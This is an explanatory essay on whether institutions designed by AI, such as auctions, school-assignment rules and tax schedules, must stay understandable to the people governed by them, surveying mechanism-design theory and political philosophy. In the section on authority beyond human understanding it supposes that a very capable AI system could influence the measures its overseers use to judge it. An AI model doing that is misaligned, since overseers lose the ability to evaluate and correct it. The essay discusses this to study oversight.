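# Should institutions designed by AI have to stay legible to the people inside them?

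## What a mechanism is and what it means to understand one

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, is the study of how to write rules for institutions such as auctions, elections, tax systems and school admissions. Economists have mostly done this work by hand, with proofs. Researchers now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to search a very large number of possible rules for the one that scores best on a goal such as revenue or equality. Some of the resulting rules are too complex for the people living under them to understand, and people disagree about whether governments and companies should use such rules. Some think everyone governed by a rule must be able to understand it. Others require only that people know how to act, that somebody competent can check the rule, or that the results are good and people have agreed to them.

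In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report or do into an outcome. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz, who began the theory in 1960, pictured people sending messages to a centre, where a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The people who send the messages and receive the outcomes are the participants, and the body that runs the mechanism is the operator.

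Under a tax of 20 per cent on income above $10,000, a person who reports an income of $30,000 gets a bill for $4,000, and the operator is the tax office. In a plurality election, the reports are ballots, the operator is the election authority, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In a school assignment system, parents submit ranked lists of schools, each school has a priority order for applicants (for example, siblings of current pupils first, then children who live nearby), and the district uses both to assign each child a seat.

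### When honesty pays

Operators usually do not know what participants want, so they have to ask, and a false answer may serve a participant better than a true one. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting the truth is always a best choice, whatever others do. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, give the condition formally, and a simplified version of it runs as follows. Let t be a participant's true preferences, r any other report the participant might make, and s the reports of everybody else. Let o(t, s) be the outcome when the participant reports t and the others report s, and let u(t, x) be the value of outcome x to somebody whose true preferences are t. The mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every participant and for all t, r and s,

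u(t, o(t, s)) ≥ u(t, o(r, s)).

Voting rules almost never meet this condition. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if an election has at least three possible outcomes and no single voter dictates the result, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. For example, supporters of a candidate running a distant third may do better by voting for their second choice. Taxes add another difficulty, because people can change what they do as well as what they report. A high rate may lead them to work less, and economists who study optimal taxation try to keep such effects small.

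A mechanism that is not strategy-proof benefits people who know the system well and harms those who are honest or poorly informed. Strategy-proofness removes that advantage in theory, but *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that participants may not recognise the honest strategy as the best one, trust it or use it.

### Three auctions

In a first-price auction, everyone hands in a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and that bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out.

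Suppose a bidder values the object at $40. In a first-price auction, bidding $40 gains the bidder nothing, because winning costs what the object is worth to them. To gain anything, the bidder has to bid less, and how much less depends on a guess about what the rivals will bid.

In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, and the highest rival bid sets the price they pay. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, works through the cases for a bidder who values the object at $40. If the highest rival bid is $30, bids of $40 and $50 both win at $30. Bidding $50 instead of $40 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the object is worth to them. The second-price auction is therefore strategy-proof, but a bidder has to think through the cases to see it.

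An ascending auction spares the bidder that work. The bidder can safely stay in while the price is below $40 and has nothing to gain by staying in above that. Economists call such a mechanism obviously strategy-proof, meaning that at the moment of choice, the worst result of playing truthfully is at least as good as the best result of doing otherwise. William Vickrey, who made the case for the second-price auction in 1961, regarded the two formats as logically the same.

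### Two ways to assign school places

School assignment shows the same contrast without any money. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *School Choice*, set out both of the procedures that matter here.

Under immediate acceptance, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first and fills its seats in priority order. Those acceptances are final. Any remaining seats go to students who ranked the school second, then third, and so on. Under deferred acceptance, students also start by applying to their first choice, but schools hold applicants only provisionally. Rejected students apply to the next school on their list, and a school drops an applicant it is holding if it needs the seat for someone with higher priority. The process ends when there are no new applications.

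Now suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 both prefer A, then B, then C. Student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3, and school B's is 2, 3, 1. (C's order never comes into play, because only one student ever applies there.)

Under immediate acceptance, if every student ranks the schools honestly, students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A permanently admits student 1, and B permanently admits student 3. Student 2 has the highest priority at B, but B is now full, so student 2 ends up at C. If student 2 had ranked B first, B would have admitted student 2 instead of student 3.

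Deferred acceptance starts the same way, with A holding student 1 and B holding student 3. Student 2, whom A has turned away, applies to B. B drops student 3 in favour of student 2. Student 3 applies to A, but A prefers to keep student 1, so student 3 goes to C.

| Procedure and lists | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance, everyone honest | A | C | B |
| Immediate acceptance, student 2 ranks B first | A | B | C |
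| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | A | B | C |

Honesty is safe for student 2 under deferred acceptance because, given the other two lists, student 2 can get only B or C, and the procedure assigns whichever of them student 2 ranks higher. Nothing student 2 writes can add A. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) calls this set of reachable schools a menu and proposes describing mechanisms to participants in these terms. Under immediate acceptance, student 2 can also get B, but only by ranking it first.

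Boston used immediate acceptance until its School Committee voted in July 2005 to replace it with deferred acceptance. Families and officials had both worked out that an honest list could backfire. The city's own guide told parents who wanted a better chance of their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools" (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006, *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*).

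### Four senses of "legible"

Until the 1990s, theorists had little reason to ask whether participants understood a mechanism. Early models represented ordinary shopping and haggling, Li notes, and people can haggle well without understanding the equations. Then economists began to write the rules of radio spectrum auctions and redesigned the clearinghouse that places American medical graduates in their first jobs. Participants now had a rulebook, and understanding it can mean at least four different things.

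The least demanding kind of understanding is knowing how to act. Under deferred acceptance, student 2 needs to know only that submitting an honest list is safe. A teacher could tell the student this without explaining how the district assigns seats.

Tracing an outcome to the rules takes more information. Student 3 held a place at B for a while before ending up at C. To trace how that happened, student 3 would need to know the procedure, the priority orders and the other students' lists, but participants normally see only their own list and result.

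Understanding a mechanism can also mean being able to detect a departure from its rules, whether through error or fraud. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) defines a group of participants as detecting a departure if the announced mechanism could not have produced the group's results, whatever everyone outside the group had reported. Suppose the district announces deferred acceptance but mistakenly sends student 3 to B and student 2 to C. The two students can prove the mistake by comparing their papers, without reconstructing the whole assignment, because student 2 prefers B to C and has higher priority at B than student 3.

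Finally, a participant may want to contest a result, which means giving someone with the power to change it a reason to do so. The operator may have followed the rules but used a wrong address, or the rule itself may be unlawful. In a 2001 case that Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez quote, a Mississippi school district refused a pupil's transfer under an unwritten policy. The state's Supreme Court held that a refusal on that basis "would clearly be arbitrary and capricious". The parents did not have to show where a proper procedure would have placed their child.

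A mechanism can be legible in one of these senses and opaque in another. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission sold $19.8 billion of spectrum rights, some of which it had first bought back from television stations in an auction with falling prices. Each station got an offer and could quit or continue. If it continued, it either sold at that price or got a lower offer. A station could easily see that it should quit once the offer fell below what staying on the air was worth to it. But the offers depended on whether the remaining stations could still fit onto the available channels without interfering with each other. That calculation involved up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million interference constraints, and Li writes that most bidders lacked the computing power to check whether the algorithms were running as intended.

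In a first-price auction, bidders have to guess how much to bid, but the winner can easily check that the invoice matches the bid. In a second-price auction, choosing a bid is simple in theory, but the winner cannot tell from the invoice whether a rival really made the bid that set the price. Grigoryan and Möller find the same contrast between immediate acceptance, which is hard to play well but easy to check, and deferred acceptance, which is easier to play well but harder to check.

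Teaching people how a mechanism works is a poor way of teaching them what to do, at least for deferred acceptance. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested this in an experiment with 542 people. They taught one group the usual step-by-step account of the procedure, and 76 per cent of that group then calculated an outcome without a mistake at the first attempt. On a separate test of whether they understood that honest ranking is best, the same group averaged 56 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure.

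It also matters who is supposed to understand the mechanism. A participant may use it only once and have little time to study it, while an expert acting for participants can study it for years and advise them. In Boston, the West Zone Parents Group did this under immediate acceptance, telling its members to pair a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. Such experts also catch mistakes. In 2020 a student's tutor, not the school system's internal audit, discovered an error that had kept dozens of Boston students from applying to the city's selective exam schools.

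Courts and auditors have access to other people's records, while parents and tutors do not. In a Wisconsin case from 2000, a student had been refused a place for lack of space. The court found the refusal arbitrary because three other students had been given places despite the same lack of space. No family could have established that from its own refusal letter. So anyone who demands that a mechanism be legible needs to specify who should understand it and what that understanding should enable them to do. A tax formula that an auditor can trace line by line may still leave a taxpayer unable to contest a bill.

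### How AI designs a rule

AI designs a mechanism by searching. People first decide which rules are candidates and how to score them, for example by the seller's revenue or the total satisfaction of voters. They may also set conditions that every candidate has to meet, such as strategy-proofness or a fixed budget. The computer then tries out a rule on past data or simulated participants, records the score, changes the rule and tries again. Some methods instead solve for the best rule directly. The process favours rules that people can follow only if the designers build that into the score, the conditions or the set of candidates.

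The idea dates from 2002, when Conitzer and Sandholm proposed treating mechanism design as an optimisation problem. The designer enters the number of participants, the preferences each might have and how likely those preferences are. The computer returns the best mechanism in which nobody gains by misreporting. In theory, requiring honesty doesn't worsen the results a designer can achieve, because of a result called the revelation principle. Any mechanism that people play strategically can be given an extra layer that takes their honest reports and plays the game for them, with the same results.

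With this approach, the computer has to solve the problem afresh for each new setting, so participants who have learned one rule may face a different one next time. The answer may also come as a table with one entry for every combination of reports. Ten voters who each rank three candidates can produce about 60 million combinations. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025) describes such an answer as a "giant inscrutable table of numbers". The tables also grow so fast that the method cannot handle large problems.

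Neural networks offered a way round the size problem. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the output scores well. In a neural auction, the network takes in bids and outputs the winners and their payments. RegretNet, the best-known such system, is named after regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting. Training adjusts its weights to raise revenue and lower regret. The finished rule consists of these weights, which are no easier to read than the table was.

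Researchers have also used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe a system called the AI Economist that sets tax rates in a simulated economy, where artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Its reward is productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. The workers change their behaviour when the taxes change, so the system always risks fitting its policy to behaviour they have already dropped. One remedy is to train in two loops, with the simulated participants adapting quickly to a given policy and the policy changing slowly over many batches of participants. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the added power of such systems often comes with a loss of interpretability and transparency.

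The most recent step uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write rules as computer code. Liu and colleagues leave one part of a mechanism blank, such as the function that decides who wins an auction, and have a language model fill it in. Code written by people then repairs any proposal that breaks a required condition. In one of their auctions, a winner who raises their bid must still win, so the repair raises the price the winner has to beat until this holds. A simulation then estimates the revenue, and the best proposals go back to the model as examples to improve on.

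Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, apply a similar loop to votes on how a city should spend part of its budget. Their score rewards total satisfaction and penalises unfairness. Under their definition of fairness, if a group of voters agrees on projects that its share of the budget could pay for, every member should end up at least as satisfied as those projects would have made them. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) uses a similar loop for hospital policies, and limits the language model to a fixed vocabulary of administrative levers so that people can read what it writes.

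Code of this kind mainly helps experts, and of the four abilities it mainly helps them with tracing an outcome. A bidder who reads the same code may still not know what to bid.

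## The view that everyone governed by a rule must be able to follow it

On the strictest view of legibility, a government or company should not govern anyone by a rule that person cannot understand, even when it works better than a simpler one. Readable code helps experts, but it is not enough to meet this standard. The view's strongest defenders disagree about how much people need to understand, and most of them allow exceptions.

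### Law that people can follow

The demand is older than AI. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of a king, Rex, who sets out to reform the law and fails in eight ways. Rex keeps one code secret and later publishes another that neither citizens nor lawyers can understand. When he finally has a clear code, his judgments bear no relation to it. Fuller draws eight conditions for law from these failures and argues that a ruler who fails completely at any one of them has no legal system.

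Three of Fuller's conditions matter most for mechanisms: rulers must publish their rules, the rules must be clear, and officials must apply the rules they have declared. Fuller's premise is that law works by giving people rules to guide their own conduct, so a ruler cannot fairly blame them for breaking a rule they had no chance to follow. Publication and clarity let people know how to act. People also need to be able to detect when officials depart from the declared rules in order to hold them to those rules. An operator that published the weights of a neural auction and applied them without exception would still fail the clarity condition.

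The political philosopher John Rawls wanted citizens to know the reasons as well as the rules. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society under a publicity condition, which means they assume that everyone will know the principles and know that everyone else knows them. The premise is that free and equal people can cooperate on fair terms only if they know what the terms are. In Rawls's later work, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarizes it, power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and only if its justification is accessible to all of them.

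Rawls was concerned with a society's main institutions, so the condition fits a national tax schedule better than a single auction. Of the four senses of legible, the condition is closest to being able to trace an outcome to the rules, though only at a general level. A taxpayer should be able to see what principle the schedule serves and how, without recalculating every bill.

### Power that people can question

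Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies the demand to computers. "Algocracy" here means a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
- Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
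- Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on the idea that a procedure's results and its treatment of people both matter. If only results mattered, Danaher argues, a court could justify abusing witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate.

Danaher gives three reasons for the second premise: companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and new algorithms run on top of older ones until nobody can follow the whole. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them. Danaher fears that public institutions could gradually end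 up the same way, because each new system would be a real improvement.

On this account, people must know more than a system's general purpose. If a tax office uses an algorithm to decide whom to audit, taxpayers must be able to "scrutinise and critically engage with the factors" it uses, although they do not need every detail. They must therefore be able to trace and contest its decisions. Code that only specialists can read would not meet this requirement. Danaher notes that computer scientists often call a system interpretable when trained colleagues can interpret it, but considers this insufficient for politics.

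Yet Danaher does not want governments to abandon such systems. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office find evaders, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. The loss of understanding has to be weighed against these gains, so the argument supports a strong presumption in favour of legibility that a large enough benefit could override.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, uses an account of power to explain why understanding matters even when the results are good. To have power over people is to be able to shape their prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. Such power threatens freedom and equality even when its holders are kind. People recover some equality by deciding who may hold power and limiting its use, but only if they can tell whether the holders are keeping to the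 limits.

Lazar concludes that "reasonably competent members of the political community" must be able to determine that those in power have the right to it and are using it properly. The powerful therefore owe the community an explanation of their decisions, including the computer systems behind them. In Lazar's example, a state always pursues justified ends, but its good results do not make its rule legitimate because its citizens can never find out whether it is acting within its powers.

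AI makes the problem worse by concentrating power. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret, to help decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

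Lazar requires an explanation to the community as a whole, mainly so that people can detect and contest departures. A school district could satisfy this requirement with an account that reasonably competent citizens can assess, even if some parents cannot follow it. Lazar also accepts that a sufficiently important moral goal can override the requirement.

### Knowing enough to defend oneself

A public explanation may do little for the person who has just lost a job or a benefit. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that individuals have their own claim to an explanation. The claim rests on their interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that this interest is weighty wherever people cannot avoid an institution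 and others in it have authority over them. Opaque rules threaten the interest, on this view, and explanations protect it better than other kinds of information, at a tolerable burden.

The case of Kyle Behm illustrates why evidence of unfairness alone may not be enough. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant before they could see anything to complain about.

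Of the four senses, this right covers knowing how to act and contesting a result. It also goes beyond them, because people need to understand a proposed rule well enough to argue about whether to adopt it. But it does not require anyone to trace the calculation. An institution can keep a complex algorithm if the institution, or experts people can consult for free, can explain the general rule and the reasons for it.

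Sometimes a person needs to know only the general rule to spot a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The algorithm estimated their fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers, who might earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others, got demands for money they did not owe. Anyone who knows about the averaging can see why those demands were wrong.

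A neural network is harder to explain this way, because the general rule given for it may be a simpler model built to imitate it. Suppose the simpler model matches the network's decisions for 95 people out of 100. The other five get an explanation that does not fit their case, and they have no way of knowing. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

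### What the designers do not know

A designer who cares only about results may still have reason to want the public to understand a mechanism. Weyl, an economist who has designed mechanisms, makes this case in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019) and criticises some of his own work there. He argues that every formal model leaves something out, that its designers cannot know in advance what it is, and that people outside their circle often do know. Those people can contribute their knowledge only if they understand the design well enough to criticise and change it. If the public judges only the final results, nobody corrects the design until it has done damage.

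Weyl accuses market designers of building institutions that the public cannot discuss or amend. In school choice, they apply principles of justice meant for a whole society to a single district. This excludes debate over desegregation, busing and taxes, which may matter more to a child's education than the assignment rule. In spectrum auctions, their models assume that bidders will not coordinate. Weyl alleges that some bidders did, and that those who profited were often market design experts on friendly terms with the designers.

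By legibility, Weyl therefore means the public's ability to criticise, reuse and recombine a design. This is closest to contesting, but it concerns the rule itself, and people who have no complaint about their own result may need it too. Weyl accepts a small loss of legibility in exchange for large improvements, provided designers can repair the loss quickly.

Weyl also doubts that theorists can define legibility formally. One definition of "obvious" mechanisms, for instance, would count chess as obvious to play, because if White has a winning strategy, following it guarantees a win and no other move can lead to anything better. The definition leaves out how hard the strategy is to find. A designer who told an AI system to search only for mechanisms that met a formal test of simplicity could run into the same problem.

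The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. Weyl cites disasters of expert planning, among them the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s, the construction of Brasília and the privatisations in Eastern Europe after communism. Weyl chose these cases because they were failures, and they do not all have the same cause. By Weyl's own account, people warned the Soviet leaders about Ukraine. The leaders distrusted the warnings and often punished those who gave them, so a plan that was easier to understand would not have made them listen.

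### Germany's voting computers

A version of the strict requirement has been law in Germany since 2009. In the 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory, counted them at the end of the day, and could print the totals. A federal technical institute had tested sample machines and the Interior Ministry had approved them, but the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing company secrets. Two people challenged the election and, after parliament rejected their objections, went to the German Federal Constitutional Court (2009).

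The court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional. It held that the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law require elections to be public. Citizens must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Voters must therefore be able to verify that the machine has recorded their vote correctly, at least as a basis for a later recount. A message on a screen did not let them do that, and neither did the printed totals, which showed only whether the machine had processed as many votes as there had been voters.

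The ministry argued that official testing and other safeguards could take the place of public monitoring. The court disagreed, for several reasons:

- Elections are the first link in the chain that gives every other public body its authority. The state's duty to run them properly does not make them legitimate by itself, and voters must be able to convince themselves that the result is right.
- In a republic, elections are the common concern of all citizens, and so is the job of monitoring them.
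- Testing takes place long before the vote, and only specialists can evaluate it. For the same reason, publishing the test reports or even the source code would contribute little.
- Rigging an election on paper takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery. A single fault or manipulation in software can affect every machine that runs it.

The court objected that citizens had no means of finding out whether a voting machine had malfunctioned or someone had tampered with it. It saw no sign that either had happened, and it let the election stand. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, had told the court that on a similar Dutch model, someone with brief training could swap the memory chip holding the software in under five minutes, but the judgment did not depend on this.

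Every citizen must therefore be able to detect a departure, but nobody has to understand how the machine works. The court suggested that a machine could print a paper record for the voter to check, which officials would then keep for a recount. It also accepted exceptions that serve other constitutional aims, such as postal voting, which helps more people take part. According to NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, the ruling effectively ended electronic voting there, and there were no further moves to adopt machines that would comply.

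A paper record solves the problem for elections because everyone already knows how to count votes. It would not solve it for a neural auction, because bidders could have a perfect paper record of every bid and still be unable to work out who should have won. If a court applied the German standard to such an auction, the operator would need a simpler rule or a quite different way for ordinary people to check it. But the judges based their reasoning on the special place of elections, so it does not automatically extend to auctions or the allocation of school places.

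### Authority beyond human understanding

The voting computers were opaque, but an engineer could have understood them. Rost imagines an artificial system that nobody could understand. It is far more capable than any human institution and has authority over a limited area, such as monitoring treaty compliance. It tries to do its job, and people can in principle suspend or replace it.

Rost calls a system opaque if people lack the access or tools to see its reasoning, and incomprehensible if they could not follow its reasoning even with full access. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, though it is a simple statistical model. Better tools may remove opacity, but an incomprehensible system could never give citizens the kind of justification that Rawls requires.

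Central bankers know more about monetary policy than the politicians who oversee them, but the gap is limited. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders with help from staff economists, and replace them. The last two checks still work if the bank is secretive. With a vastly more capable AI system, all these checks would weaken together, because each requires overseers to judge for themselves how well the institution is performing.

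People might instead judge such a system by its record. Rost finds two problems with this. The system's actions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise, and the system may be able to influence the measures people use to judge it.

One objection is that a test built from democratic theory was bound to fail a system that people cannot understand. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well and secret sentencing software doing badly. That shows the test can distinguish between institutions, but not that a system with excellent results ought to have to pass it.

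The argument also only partly applies to the mechanisms that AI designs today. A tax schedule, for example, is fixed once a legislature adopts it, and it cannot anticipate its overseers or influence their measures. Officials can test it on as many hypothetical taxpayers as they like. A system that continually rewrote the schedule in response to events would be much closer to the case Rost describes.

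### Relying on others to understand

Citizens already leave most of the work of understanding rules to other people. Few taxpayers read the tax code, and those with complicated affairs hire an accountant. Voters learn about laws from parties and the press. In Boston, a parents' group worked out how to rank schools, and a tutor discovered the error in exam-school admissions. If people can live under institutions that others understand for them, it seems unreasonable to demand more of a rule just because AI designed it.

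Fuller conceded much of this. He thought a law was worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred read it, because others would follow the example of those who knew it and critics could judge both the law and the officials who applied it.

Danaher replies to the objection by saying that relying on experts is a compromise, which people should probably overcome if they can. This reply is weak because he gives no reason to think they can, and if the compromise is acceptable now, complete understanding cannot be a condition of legitimacy. His other reply is better. He argues that the new systems widen the gap between those who control them and everybody else, so an arrangement that works today may stop working.

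Citizens can rely on experts and journalists today because these people can understand the rules, do not all answer to the operator, and face competition. A client who distrusts one accountant can go to another, and newspapers have an interest in exposing each other's mistakes. With a neural auction, neither the bidder nor the bidder's adviser can interpret the weights. If the operator also keeps them secret, only its own experts have access, and bidders lack the independent help that the objection depends on.

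This reply supports a weaker requirement than the strict view's. For most mechanisms, it is enough that participants can choose and replace independent people who can follow the rule. Vredenburgh's free experts would qualify if they did not work for the institution. The strict requirement is most convincing for vote counting, because citizens use elections to replace a government they no longer trust, and they cannot depend on that government's experts to tell them who won.

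## The view that people need only know how to act

On a more permissive view, a mechanism may be as complex as its designers like, provided every participant knows how to act. The other three senses of legible would be optional. A school district would have to give parents a convincing reason to rank schools honestly, but it would not have to explain how its computer fills the seats.

Market designers have done the most to develop this view. Li argues that simple choices save people effort, stop sophisticated participants from profiting at the expense of others, and remove the need to trust the designer. Simple choices also help the operator by making behaviour more predictable. But Li notes that an operator dealing with unsophisticated people might benefit more from rules that confuse them.

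Under this view, a proof that honesty is best is not enough if only economists can follow it, so designers need a way to tell whether an ordinary participant could see what to do.

### When the best choice is obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a test. Take a plan S that tells a participant what to do at every point in the mechanism, and any alternative plan S′. Find each point at which the two plans first call for different actions. S is obviously dominant if, at every such point,

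best possible payoff under S′ ≤ worst possible payoff under S.

"Possible" here allows for anything the participant cannot see or control, including chance and other people's past and future moves. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if the truthful plan passes this test for every participant, whatever their preferences.

When everyone reports once and at the same time, the formula differs only slightly from the one for ordinary strategy-proofness. The ordinary condition, u(t, o(t, s)) ≥ u(t, o(r, s)), compares an honest report t with a false report r while holding the other people's reports s fixed. The obvious version requires

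u(t, o(t, s)) ≥ u(t, o(r, s′)) for every s and s′.

The worst outcome a person could get from an honest report, given all the ways others might report, must be at least as good as the best outcome they could get from a false one.

The bidder who values an object at $40 gains nothing by quitting an ascending auction at $30. If the bidder stays in and plans to quit at $40, they either win at a price between $30 and $40 or lose and pay nothing. The worst result of staying is therefore as good as the best result of quitting. Above $40, the best result of staying is no better than quitting, and the bidder risks paying more than the object is worth to them.

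A sealed second-price auction fails the test, as a comparison between bidding $40 and bidding $50 shows:

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding $40 | Gain from bidding $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $10 |
| $45 | $0 | −$5 |
| $60 | $0 | $0 |

In each row, bidding $40 is at least as good as bidding $50. But a bidder who does not compare the bids row by row knows only that bidding $40 might gain nothing and bidding $50 might gain $10, and may well choose $50. In laboratory experiments, bidders make far more mistakes in this format than in ascending auctions.

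### What a participant can safely ignore

Li also proved that a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof exactly when every participant can see from a partial description of it that truthful play is best. The description lists the questions the participant might face, the answers they may give, and the outcomes that might follow each series of answers, but it leaves out how the outcome depends on what other people do.

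A third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, shows why the second-price auction does not support this view. In both auctions, people hand in a bid, then either win at a price no higher than that bid or pay nothing, but the best bid differs. If the rivals in a third-price auction bid $45 and $30, a bidder who values the item at $40 loses by bidding $40 but wins at $30 by bidding $50. Someone who knows only the rules the two auctions share cannot tell which one they are in, so they cannot know that honest bidding is best.

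The proof generalises this example. If a mechanism fails the test at some point, Li can construct another that fits the same description, but in which honesty leads to its worst possible result and the alternative to its best. If the mechanism passes, no such construction can make honesty a mistake. The participant's reasoning would therefore be the same whether the missing part of the description was a short formula or a neural network with millions of weights.

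Another of Li's theorems concerns trust in an operator who deals with each participant privately and can make binding promises only about things that participant would notice. Li shows that such an operator can carry out a rule while keeping honesty best for everyone exactly when an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can carry it out. In a second-price auction, a winner who bid $40 would not notice if the operator invented a rival bid of $39, and a bidder who suspects this has reason to bid less. In an ascending auction, the operator could also invent rivals to push up the price. The bidder would pay more, but staying in until the price reached $40 would still be the best plan.

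### Looking one step ahead

Li's test assumes that people can plan all their own future moves, which is why it counts a winning strategy in chess as obvious. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) drops this assumption and lets k stand for the number of future moves a participant can plan. An action passes its test if the worst result of taking it and following the plan is at least as good as the best result of doing something else now. The worst result must allow for anything the participant might do after the planned moves.

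With no limit on k, this is Li's test. Pycia and Troyan call a mechanism one-step simple if it passes with k = 1. The ascending auction passes this test, though chess does not. At $30, the bidder can plan to stay in now and quit at $31, which will gain either $10 or nothing. At $31, the bidder can revise the plan and aim to quit at $32. The bidder can keep revising the plan this way and stay in until $40, without having planned to do so at the start or at any later step.

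With k = 0, even the ascending auction usually fails, because a bidder who cannot plan at all must consider that they might stay in too long and pay $60. A fixed-price shop passes because the buyer makes one decision and knows what will follow. Pycia and Troyan prove that every mechanism in this strictest class is equivalent to one in which each person moves at most once and chooses from a set of options, possibly with prices attached.

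Stricter grades can leave the designer fewer options. A seller who posts a price of $30 may sell to somebody who values the object at $35 while somebody who values it at $90 is still in the queue. In an ascending auction, the second buyer would have won. But in auctions of a single object, one-step simple mechanisms can achieve every allocation that is achievable under Li's test, so a designer could avoid the chess problem by limiting an AI's search to those mechanisms, without losing any of these allocations.

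Some mechanisms give people no choice that is always best, but these mechanisms still differ in how much reasoning they require. Li describes a test by the economists Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li for these cases. Suppose a buyer and a seller each name a price in secret and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller has to guess what the buyer will offer, which depends on the buyer's guess about the seller, and so on without end. If the seller instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the buyer only has to compare the price with what the object is worth to them. The seller still has to estimate that value, but doesn't have to guess what the buyer thinks about the seller.

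### Choosing from a menu

An operator cannot always redesign a mechanism to make the best choice obvious. No version of deferred acceptance passes Li's test, for example, except under unusual priority orders. The menus of reachable outcomes that *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* proposes offer another way, because the operator keeps the procedure and changes only the explanation. A menu description has two steps:

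1. The operator uses everyone else's reports to work out the participant's menu.
2. The participant gets whichever outcome on the menu they ranked highest.

Honesty is the best strategy because a participant's report cannot change their menu of possible outcomes, and an honest report gets them the outcome they like most on that menu. In a second-price auction, the options are to buy the object at the highest rival bid or to leave without it.

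For deferred acceptance, the operator can find a student's menu by removing the student and running the procedure in reverse, with schools making offers to students. The menu is every school that would prefer the student to whomever it ends up with. In the earlier example with three schools, without student 2, student 1 gets A, student 3 gets B, and C stays empty. School A prefers student 1 to student 2, so it is not on the menu. B prefers student 2 to student 3, and C has a free seat, so student 2 can have either. Student 2 gets B, as under the usual procedure.

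The economist Peter Hammond published a theorem in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if every participant always gets their favourite item from their menu. Every strategy-proof mechanism therefore has a menu description, even if nobody can interpret the calculations inside it. An operator could find a student's menu by running the software once for each school, with a list that names only that school, and noting which schools admit the student. A neural auction with regret above zero has no menu description, because some bidders would not get their favourite item.

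Menus make it clear why students should rank schools honestly, but they may hide other properties of the mechanism. Each description covers only one student, so it does not show why the results for all students are compatible, with no school assigned more pupils than it has seats. Students also do not see the operator work out the menu, so even if they follow the argument for honesty, they have to trust that their own list did not affect the menu.

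### The American spectrum auction

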